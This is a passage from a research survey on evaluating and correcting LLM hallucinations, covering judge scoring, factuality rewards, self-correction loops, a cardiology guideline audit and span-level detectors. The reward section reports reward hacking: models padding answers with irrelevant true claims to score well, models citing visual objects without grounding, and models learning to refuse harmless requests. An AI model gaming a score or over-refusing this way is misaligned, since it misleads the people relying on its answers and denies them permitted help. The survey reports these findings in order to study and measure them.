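The same score can mean different things from different judges. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges rate how hallucinated answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, then grouped each judge's scores into three clusters, for no, weak and strong hallucination. The strong cluster began at 76 for Llama-3.1-8B, 71 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67 for OpenAI's o3. A score of 70 would therefore count as weak hallucination from the first two judges and strong from o3. The judges rated partly different sets of answers, which may account for some of the gap.

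Even with a single judge, models with similar averages can fail on different inputs. Lee and colleagues gave five models the same 200 prompts, which they had edited to provoke hallucinations. Each model scored at least 80 on 107 to 114 of the prompts, so the models look about equally vulnerable. But all five scored at least 80 on only 20 prompts, and the correlations between models' scores on individual prompts ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and noise in its scores probably lowers these correlations somewhat.

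Reporting only a judge's most likely rating discards more information than reporting the mean. In the G-Eval example, a 60 percent chance of a 3 and a 40 percent chance of a 4 gave a mean of 3.4. If the 40 percent chance were of a 1 instead, the mean would fall to 2.2, but the most likely rating would still be 3. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean worked better than the most likely rating whether judges rated answers singly, in pairs or in lists. They also found that asking a judge to reason in writing first can collapse the spread of its ratings, which often made its judgments worse.

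A mean can't distinguish an answer that is certainly a 3 from one that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 5. People also disagree about ratings, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reproduce the distribution of human ratings instead of a single value.

### Scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a score to train a model, by rewarding answers that score well. Training can then reward answers that do well only because of what the score leaves out. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore, which checks the claims in an answer against Google search results. An answer whose only claim is correct has the same share of supported claims as an answer with 50 claims, all correct, and is far easier to write. In one early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said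 it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their remedy was a reward with three parts. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported,

reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

The first part is roughly the share of claims that are supported, and the second rewards detail. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

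| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding support and detail together produced the highest factuality scores but the least useful answers, because the model added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. Including the judge's preference in the reward fixed this but lowered factuality by a few points.

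Rewarding support alone did not make the answers less detailed. This may be because of the "+ 1" in the formula, which gives a single correct claim a reward of 0.5 and 50 correct claims 0.98. In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own most accurate answers. The share of claims supported rose to 55.9 percent, but the answers became less detailed, with supported claims per answer falling from 23.5 to 17.5. The factuality figures in the final evaluation also came from VeriScore, and no people checked the answers, so some of the gains may come from the model learning what scores well on VeriScore.

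*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a reward for the correct final answer with the average support for the sentences in the model's reasoning. A model could raise that average by adding trivial sentences, but they wouldn't earn it the reward for a correct answer. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that received a bonus for visual evidence mentioned objects without basing their answers on the image. Models also learned to refuse harmless requests when the rewards made refusing the safer choice.

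## What happens when the verdict is used to correct the answer?

Most correction loops, which use the verdict to repair a single answer, have five steps:

1. Draft. A model answers the question.
2. Check. An evaluator, which papers on loops often call a verifier, looks for errors in the draft.
3. Feedback. The verifier or another model describes each error, for example "the trial report mentions two people who stopped".
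4. Rewrite. A model revises the draft using the feedback.
5. Stop. The loop ends when the check finds no errors or after a set number of rounds. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Suppose the blood pressure answer goes through a loop that stops when the claim-fraction score reaches 1. The verifier flags the claim about stroke and the claim that nobody stopped taking the drug. Any of the three rewrites below would end the loop.

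| Rewrite | Supported claims | All claims | Score | What a reader learns about dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | nobody stopped (false) |
| Delete both flagged claims | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | nothing |
| Delete the stroke claim and write "some people stopped taking the drug" | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | some people stopped |
| Delete the stroke claim and write "two people stopped taking the drug because of dizziness" | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | two people stopped, because of dizziness |

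Deleting both claims is the easiest repair, and the stopping rule does not favor the full correction over it. Deletion gets a perfect score but leaves out a side effect that patients would want to know about.

### Loops that check from memory

In the simplest loops, the model checks its own draft without any outside information. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs scored about 20 points higher on average than the first drafts. The largest gains came on tasks such as making a reply more engaging or fitting up to 30 required concepts into a sentence. On math problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The models rarely detected their mistakes, and for 94 percent of the math answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When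 an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than five points.

Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. On a task of reversing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. A bare "unsupported" label is closer to generic feedback.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to make self-checking more reliable by hiding the draft from the model while it checks the facts. The model writes a draft and a list of questions to test its facts. It then answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft, and revises the draft to match those answers. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago,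 and the revised list left her out. On list questions like this one, about 17 percent of the entries in Llama 65B's drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70 percent of the separate questions correctly.

Chain-of-Verification removed some correct material along with the errors. On the list questions, the best version cut wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct entries also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies lost a smaller share of their correct material. Their FActScore rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Supported facts therefore fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, so most of the removed facts were unsupported.

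A model that checks its draft from memory can only find errors that conflict with what it remembers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers for this reason, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. Such a check also measures factuality rather than groundedness, because the model never compares the draft with a source.

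### Loops that use outside feedback

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong after each failed attempt, and the agent reads its last few reflections before trying again. In a test on simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, a simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Reflexion solved 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone.

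Reflexion also improved accuracy by 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In that test, however, a program checked each attempt against an answer key, which a deployed assistant does not have, and gave the agent the result.

*CRITIC* (2023) uses tools instead of an answer key. The model criticizes its draft using a search engine or a code interpreter, revises it, and stops when it judges the answer correct. The method did not work without the tools, so the outside information seems to matter more than the criticism itself.

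RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is closer to a faithfulness evaluator. It searches for evidence about the claims in a finished draft, checks whether the evidence agrees, and edits the draft where it doesn't. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that an edit can be supported by evidence and still change what the text was meant to convey. In the blood pressure answer, for example, replacing "nobody stopped taking the drug" with "120 people took the drug" would produce a supported claim about something else.

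### Why self-correction often fails

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much earlier successes at self-correction had depended on answer keys. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and tried again for up to two rounds. In one version, a program used the key to stop the loop once the answer was right, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether its answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

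| Model and questions | First answer | After the loop, with key | After the loop, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, a right answer could never become wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Without it, accuracy fell in all four cases. On the math questions, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it toward another option.

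Some of the gains reported for Self-Refine came from an unclear first prompt. The task was to write a sentence that included required concepts, and the first prompt did not make this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues stated it fully at the start, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available or when developers have trained the model extensively to correct itself. Prompting alone works only on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as Chain-of-Verification's lists, where the model can check each entry separately.

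Kamoi and colleagues also object to comparisons in which the loop has better information than the first draft. RARR uses a search engine to correct the draft but not to write it. Its evaluation can show that its final answers are better than those of other methods, but not that correcting a draft gives better answers than writing one with the same search results.

Training has since made self-correction more reliable. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, which trains a model on its own attempts at correction. On a set of competition math problems, the model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share of wrong answers that it fixed rose from 9.5 to 14.5 percent.

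### When a loop does more good than harm

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning as separate steps and then judged its answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and started again from there.

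In each round, the models correctly judged between 70 and 87 percent of the answers still in the loop, but they recognized a shrinking share of the correct ones. Part of this decline is a selection effect. An answer leaves the loop when the model accepts it, so the correct answers that remain include many that the model has already rejected. Each further rejection still leads to another rewrite, which could make them wrong.

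Overall, the loop fixed 10.8 percent of the answers that were wrong at first and broke 3.9 percent of those that were right. Whether such rates improve accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a general condition. A loop helps only if

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* > *p* × *f* × *b*

Here *p* is the share of items that are right before the loop. The verifier catches a share *c* of the wrong items, and the rewrite repairs a share *r* of those. The verifier also mistakenly flags a share *f* of the right items, and the rewrite damages a share *b* of those. For a faithfulness evaluator, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is 1 minus the keep rate.

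With a fix rate (*c* × *r*) of 10.8 percent and a break rate (*f* × *b*) of 3.9 percent, the loop raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73 percent of the answers start out right. At the same rates, if 90 percent started out right, the loop would fix 1.1 answers in a hundred and break 3.5. A stronger model would probably have better rates, but the loop could still break some of its correct answers.

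### The cardiology study

In most tests of correction loops, the verifier's verdicts go unchecked. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked the verdicts by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They prepared 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, of which 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts such as a treatment threshold. A practicing internist reviewed and approved every question.

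GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split each answer into claims and compared the general medical claims with five passages retrieved from a hand-checked copy of the guidelines. It labeled each claim supported, contradicted or absent. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the contradicted claims, for up to three rounds. The loop did not act on absent claims, so in the blood pressure answer it would rewrite the claim about dropouts and leave the one about stroke.

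The team ran each question three times under each of four retrieval settings, for 1,920 runs in total. The settings differed in how finely they divided the guidelines into passages and whether they limited the search to the relevant guideline or section. The team then examined all 606 claims that the verifier had flagged in its first check, and the internist confirmed the ones that appeared to be real errors.

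| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flagged claims were real errors. Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs, so the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims. The next table shows what happened to them.

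| Outcome | Real errors (59) | Flagged by mistake (75) | Correct by another source (18) | Other guideline version (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome differed between runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

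The loop fixed 38 of the 59 real errors. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors, because the verifier flagged them by mistake and GPT-5.4 changed them. The rewriting prompt gave GPT-5.4 each flagged claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, but apparently not the guideline passage, so GPT-5.4 would have had nothing to check the reason against. The loop weakened another 28 claims that agreed with the guideline or another source. Weakening a claim is safer than introducing an error, but it gives the doctor a vaguer answer when the original was defensible.

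### Why a clean final check doesn't prove an answer correct

In 85 to 95 percent of the loops, depending on the retrieval setting, the verifier flagged no claims in the final answer. The model may have fixed the errors, but it may also have weakened a claim until it passed, or the verifier may have missed a claim that was still wrong.

To estimate how many errors the verifier missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. Two of them gave the threshold for a fast atrial heart rate as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they chose the sample and estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 6.7. That would be about 452 errors across all 14,274 accepted claims, with an interval from 95 to 963. The verifier caught 284 errors, so it may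 well have accepted more than it caught, though the interval is too wide to be sure.

The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims. Of these, 49 were real errors, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced. The other 27 had never been wrong. Counting flags would therefore overstate the known errors by more than half and miss every error the verifier had accepted.

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 percent, contained a genuine error, which they describe as roughly a tenfold reduction from the original 284. But this compares a number of answers with a number of claims. The number of claims with known errors fell from 284 to 49, or to about a sixth. The 1.7 percent also leaves out errors that the verifier accepted, so the true figure is probably several times higher. Even 95 accepted errors, the low end of the estimate, could affect 5 percent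 of the answers.

The study has other limits. One internist made all the clinical judgments, and both models in the loop came from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 wrote its first drafts without the guidelines, so the loop probably had more errors to fix than it would in a system that retrieved the guidelines first.

When GPT-5.4 rechecked the flagged claims, it did not flag those behind 20 of the 44 instances in which rewriting had done harm, so requiring both models to flag a claim would have prevented those 20. This requirement would also have reduced mistaken flags from 235 to 113, but the number of real errors caught would have fallen from 284 to 234.

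Dastidar's formula shows that correction can create about as many errors as it fixes when most claims are already supported. Suppose 95 percent of claims start out supported and the verifier has Reader A's average keep and catch rates, 89.1 and 66.6 percent. Suppose also that rewriting repairs 64 percent of the errors caught and damages 20 percent of the claims flagged by mistake, as in the cardiology study. For every hundred claims, the loop would then fix about 2.1 errors and create about 2.1 new ones. These figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

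### Separate verifiers and recalculation

Several 2026 results suggest that a correction loop works better when something other than the writing model does the checking. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check reasoning against supplied passages for questions that required facts from several passages. This verifier checked each step before the writing model began the next. If a step failed, the verifier returned a diagnosis and a suggestion, and the writing model could retry up to three times.

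Five writing models averaged 76.7 percent accuracy with no check, 75.2 percent when they checked themselves, and 85.6 percent with the separate verifier. The verifier's suggestions mattered more than its diagnoses. With Llama-3.1-8B as the writing model, accuracy was 85.4 percent with suggestions alone, as high as with both, and 77.9 percent with diagnoses alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from a second trained model helping to solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues also removed test questions whose reasoning their pipeline could not verify, which probably favored the verifier.

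In a smaller test, they removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to recognize the gap and write a search query. Accuracy rose from 44.9 percent without the search to 85.8 percent with it. No amount of rewriting could have supplied the missing passage. A loop can choose to search instead of rewriting only if its verifier separates absent claims from contradicted ones. (GSAR, Kamelhar's design for AI agents, has three possible actions for a similar reason.)

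A conventional program can also do part of the checking. Dastidar tested this on Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. A large model edits a spreadsheet, and an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculates every formula. A small trained model then compares the resulting values with the task, and the large model fixes any problems. On 400 tasks, checking and repair raised the share solved from 89.75 to 91.25 percent, a gain of six tasks. The check caught about a fifth of the wrong spreadsheets, and the large model repaired about three quarters of those. Dastidar saw no case where a false alarm spoiled a correct spreadsheet.

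When the large model compared the values itself, the loop fixed two tasks instead of six. Such small counts are weak evidence, and they come from the company that sells Leni. But they fit Kwon and colleagues' results, where self-checking lowered accuracy and a separate verifier raised it.

### What a loop discards

A loop normally returns only its last draft. Unless the developer logs each round, the original claim is lost, along with the reason for the change and the passage the verifier consulted. Nobody can then tell whether a vague sentence was vague from the start or started as a precise, defensible claim that the loop weakened until it passed.

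Some of this information would also be useful while the model is correcting its answer. Samanta and colleagues' basic method discards the model's account of what went wrong when the model restarts from an earlier step. Passing that account to the next attempt nearly doubled the improvement for the two GPT-OSS models, which judged their own answers most reliably, though smaller models made little use of it. Reflexion keeps such accounts, but usually only the last one to three.

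Masimov and colleagues could audit their loop because it recorded a verdict, a reason and the identifier of a guideline passage for each claim it checked, and linked every rewrite to the claims that prompted it. Without such a log, an editor who received the blood pressure answer with both flagged claims deleted would see three supported claims and a perfect score. The editor would not know that the assistant had first said no one stopped taking the drug, or that the verifier had found the two dropouts in the trial report.

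## Can an evaluator locate the error and name its kind?

Some evaluators mark each unsupported stretch of text, called a span, instead of giving one label to the answer or to a whole claim. In the blood pressure answer, such an evaluator might mark "Nobody" in the claim about dropouts and the entire claim about stroke. An editor would then know where to look and, if the evaluator also named the kind of error, whether to correct the words or look for another source.

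### RAGTruth's marked spans

Many span detectors train on RAGTruth, which also supplies more than half of the claims in LLM-AggreFact. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark for retrieval systems with human annotations detailed enough to test a detector token by token.

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarized news articles, or described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response and sorted them into four categories. The examples below are invented.

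| Category | What the words do | Example for the blood pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | contradict the source openly | "Nobody stopped taking the drug" |
| Subtle conflict | shift the meaning or severity of what the source states | "Two people stopped because of fainting" (the report has dizziness) |
| Evident baseless information | add details with no basis in the source | "The trial took place in Boston" |
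| Subtle baseless information | add inferences, opinions or common assumptions | "Patients were pleased with the results" |

In a real case, the source recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model's answer gave the range for the best pictures as weeks 20 to 32, and the annotators marked this as an evident conflict.

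RAGTruth counts additions as errors even when they are true, but it separately marks those that may be true. Developers who would accept the remark about stroke can therefore leave out the marked spans, much as they could with FaithBench's Benign label.

The annotators marked 14,289 spans, and 43 percent of the responses contained at least one. Baseless information was much more common than conflict. The two annotators agreed on 91.8 percent of responses but only 78.8 percent of spans, so people find it harder to agree on which words are wrong than on whether a response contains an error.

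RAGTruth's annotators also missed errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later project, RAGTruth++, relabeled 408 of the responses and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. The sample originally had about 0.2 marked spans per response, compared with 0.8 in the full dataset, so the tenfold increase probably doesn't apply to RAGTruth as a whole. But a detector still loses points whenever it finds an error the annotators didn't mark.

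### Training a detector on the spans

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a small classifier to give a verdict on every token of an answer. The method has five steps:

1. Join the source, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. Label each answer token 1 if it falls inside a human-marked span and 0 if it doesn't. Tokens in the source and question get no label.
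3. Train the model to predict the labels.
4. For a new answer, compute the probability that each token is unsupported.
5. Join neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

Step 2 discards RAGTruth's four categories, so LettuceDetect can't tell a conflict from a baseless addition. In return, the system is fast, checking 30 to 60 answers a second on a single GPU. The larger version has 396 million parameters.

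Researchers usually score span detectors by counting characters:

- precision = characters marked by both the detector and the annotators ÷ characters marked by the detector
- recall = characters marked by both ÷ characters marked by the annotators
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the annotators mark all 30 characters of "Nobody stopped taking the drug" and a detector marks only the six in "Nobody", the detector's precision is 100 percent, its recall is 20 percent, and its F1 is 33 percent.

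Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a successor to LettuceDetect that writes out the faulty spans as text. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, rewarded a 4-billion-parameter detector for high span F1. When the detector did badly on a training example, a larger model pointed to the faulty step in the detector's reasoning and asked a guiding question, without giving away the answer. The table shows results on RAGTruth's test set, in percent. For whole answers, F1 measures only whether the detector flagged the right answers.

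| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 | not reported |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 | not reported |
| LettuceDetect successor (2 billion parameters) | 60.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| SOPO (4 billion parameters) | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 84.8 |

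Even SOPO misses about 40 percent of the characters annotators marked, and a third of what it marks is text they left unmarked. The prompted models, the newest of which date from 2025, find more of the errors but mark far too much text. Some of their apparent false alarms may be errors the annotators overlooked.

A detector can also be good at detecting faulty answers without being good at locating the faults in them. LettuceDetect's successor scores higher than the original at classifying whole answers but slightly lower at locating the faulty spans.

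Detectors trained on documents may fail on other kinds of sources. Kovács and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on coding assistants' answers, where an error might be one invented function name in an otherwise correct line, and its span F1 was 17 percent. Their own detector, trained on such answers, reached 60 percent, and the best prompted model reached 22 percent. The prompted models tended to flag new code as unsupported because it wasn't yet in the source files.

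### Naming the kind of error

The successor also labels each span as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference, such as one to a section that doesn't exist. Its span F1 was 68.9 percent across the whole test set, which mixes code, tool output and documents. The score fell to 58.5 percent when a span counted only if its category was also correct, and to 46.8 percent when it had to have the correct subcategory out of 13.

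*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker that gives, for each sentence of a text, the relevant source sentences, the type of error, an explanation and a correction. For the claim about dropouts, it would ideally return the trial report's sentence about the two people, a short explanation of the conflict, and a corrected sentence.

Few human-labeled examples contain all of this, so LLMs wrote the training data:

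1. An LLM summarizes a news story or Wikipedia article.
2. Another LLM finds the source sentences behind each sentence of the summary. Three LLMs vote on whether they support it, and a model rewrites the sentence until it passes.
3. An LLM plants an error of a chosen type and explains the change. One of the nine methods turns a forecast into a fact, so that "the company forecast growth" becomes "the company grew".
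4. The original sentence serves as the correction.

This produced 15,660 training examples. A separate test set has 519 examples, which GPT-4.1 filtered for mistakes. Human annotators then checked 140 of them and found two with wrong labels.

The next table shows how often the Qwen3-8B version of InFi-Checker named the right error type. The "planted" columns come from the new test set. The "natural" columns come from FRANK, an older collection of news summaries in which people labeled the errors that summarization models had made.

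| Type of error | What is wrong | InFi-Checker, planted | GPT-4o, planted | InFi-Checker, natural | GPT-4o, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the action or relation | 92.9% | 84.7% | 42.2% | 59.1% |
| Entity | the person or thing | 90.5% | 61.9% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| Circumstance | a detail such as time or place | 86.2% | 44.8% | 49.4% | 24.8% |
| Co-reference | whom or what a phrase refers to | 100.0% | 75.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
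| Discourse link | the order or cause of events | 90.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Extrinsic | information from outside the source | 97.4% | 94.7% | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| No error | nothing | 88.1% | 91.7% | 80.1% | 69.1% |

InFi-Checker averaged about 92 percent at naming the type of planted errors, and GPT-4o about 65. The gap was widest for errors in discourse links, where GPT-4o named none of the 30 correctly and usually reported no error. InFi-Checker also locates errors fairly well, though only to the sentence. Its average fell to 88 percent when it had to identify both the faulty sentence and the error type.

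On natural errors, the checker averages only 39 percent, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a summary in FRANK can contain several types of error while the checker usually names one. The checker can also detect an error but name the wrong type. Still, the named type would often mislead an editor who relied on it.

### Does the extra detail cost accuracy?

A checker that has to name error types, quote evidence and write corrections might get worse at deciding whether a claim is supported. Bai and colleagues tested this on six two-label datasets, using the versions that Seo and colleagues had cleaned in their audit. The score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. InFi-Checker scored 83.7 percent, ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B at 81.4 and behind GPT-5 at 85.9. A second version, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.5, so the result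 depends on the underlying model.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". It averaged 69.9 percent on the six datasets, below the 73.6 percent it scored before this training. The detailed training data therefore helped, but the error types may not be the reason, since the two-label version apparently also left out the evidence, explanations and corrections. In tests on the Llama version, going through the text sentence by sentence mattered most. Without it, accuracy at naming planted errors fell from 90.9 to 61.2 percent.

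The detail does cost time. InFi-Checker takes 34 to 38 seconds per text, in which LettuceDetect could check more than a thousand answers.

### Planted errors as test data

Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks by how their errors arose. Models make natural errors while doing an ordinary task, as in RAGTruth and FRANK. Models also make semi-natural errors, but researchers provoke them, for example by withholding the text needed to answer a question. Researchers create synthetic errors directly, as in InFi-Check.

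Researchers who plant errors know exactly where each one is and what type it is, and they can produce as many errors of rare types as they want. But a detector can learn patterns specific to the model that planted the errors. When Bai and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plant them, InFi-Checker's average fell from 92 to 82 percent. It still scored far above the other models, so it had not learned only one model's patterns. Kovács and colleagues discarded planted errors that contained giveaway words such as "incorrect".

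Planted errors may also be easier to locate, because each is a small replacement in an otherwise correct answer. Kovács and colleagues' detector had a span F1 of 81.7 percent on planted errors in answers about Wikipedia pages and 86.6 percent on those in answers about software documentation, but only 57.4 percent on RAGTruth's natural errors. The origin of the errors explains only part of this gap, because the texts also differ and RAGTruth's human annotators marked the boundaries of errors less consistently. Still, a detector that scores well on planted errors will probably do worse on real answers.

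### Why span scores are hard to compare

The score also depends on the unit that annotators marked and on the formula. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether they compare it with marked characters, words, named entities or sentences, using the usual metric for each.

Even when annotators use the same unit, they draw the boundaries differently. Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset from a 2025 competition, keeps every annotator's marks instead of merging them. Its English test set has 154 examples and 1,665 sets of spans, or about 11 per example. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed. In 22.3 percent of the pairs, both annotators marked the same places but one drew narrower boundaries, such as "Nobody" instead of "Nobody stopped taking the drug", and neither was wrong.

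Exact-span F1 gives no credit unless the boundaries are identical. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that match a reference span exactly, and its recall is the share of reference spans that a prediction matches exactly. Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient measure, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any prediction that lies inside a reference span:

- coverage precision = predicted spans that lie fully inside a reference span ÷ all predicted spans
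- coverage recall = reference spans that contain at least one predicted span ÷ all reference spans
- Span Coverage F1 = 2 × coverage precision × coverage recall ÷ (coverage precision + coverage recall)

The claim about dropouts shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Annotators mark | Detector marks | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole claim | "Nobody" | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
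| "Nobody" | the whole claim | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| the whole claim | the letter "N" | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |

To test the measures on real marks, Belikova and Rykov treated each Mu-SHROOM annotator in turn as the detector and the others as the reference. In one version, the reference contained the characters that a majority of the others had marked. In the other, it contained every character that at least one had marked. They also tested an artificial detector that marked one character in each reference span.

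| Metric | Majority as reference | Union as reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The annotators' marks were the same in both versions, but widening the reference cut their exact-span F1 by three quarters and nearly doubled their Span Coverage F1. The artificial detector got a perfect score on the new measure while marking only 3.1 percent of the reference text, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap such as character F1.

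In the table, a careful human reached a character F1 of only 0.653 against the majority of the other annotators, close to SOPO's 63.3 percent on RAGTruth. The datasets differ too much to treat the human score as a ceiling, but some of a detector's apparent error is probably disagreement about boundaries.

Scores by error type are no easier to compare, because RAGTruth's categories describe how the marked words relate to the source, whereas most of InFi-Check's types describe which part of the sentence is wrong. Entity errors can therefore fall into different RAGTruth categories, since one may contradict the source and another may name someone the source never mentions. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not rank its detector against LettuceDetect and MiniCheck, because the training data, settings and metrics differ.

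### What spans still miss

Like a claim-fraction score, span marking can't show omissions such as the missing placebo result, because a detector can mark only words that are in the answer. It can't show errors of emphasis either. If the answer opened with the 8 mmHg drop and mentioned the placebo result only at the end, every word would be supported, but a reader could still overestimate the drug's effect.

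A span also doesn't show what the detector compared it with. RAGTruth's published examples include notes that quote the source, but the dataset doesn't link marked words to source passages, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out. Yu and colleagues built RT4CHART to supply that link. It splits an answer into claims, compares each claim with small groups of source sentences, and then checks the claim again against the whole source. For each claim, it returns the words in the answer, a label (supported, contradicted or absent), and the source sentences the label is based on. Its span F1 was 47.5 percent on RAGTruth's test set, but Yu and colleagues had relabeled that set, so the score can't be compared with those of the detectors above.

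Most span detectors return nothing for supported text, so an editor still can't tell which claims the trial report supports and which the press release supports.

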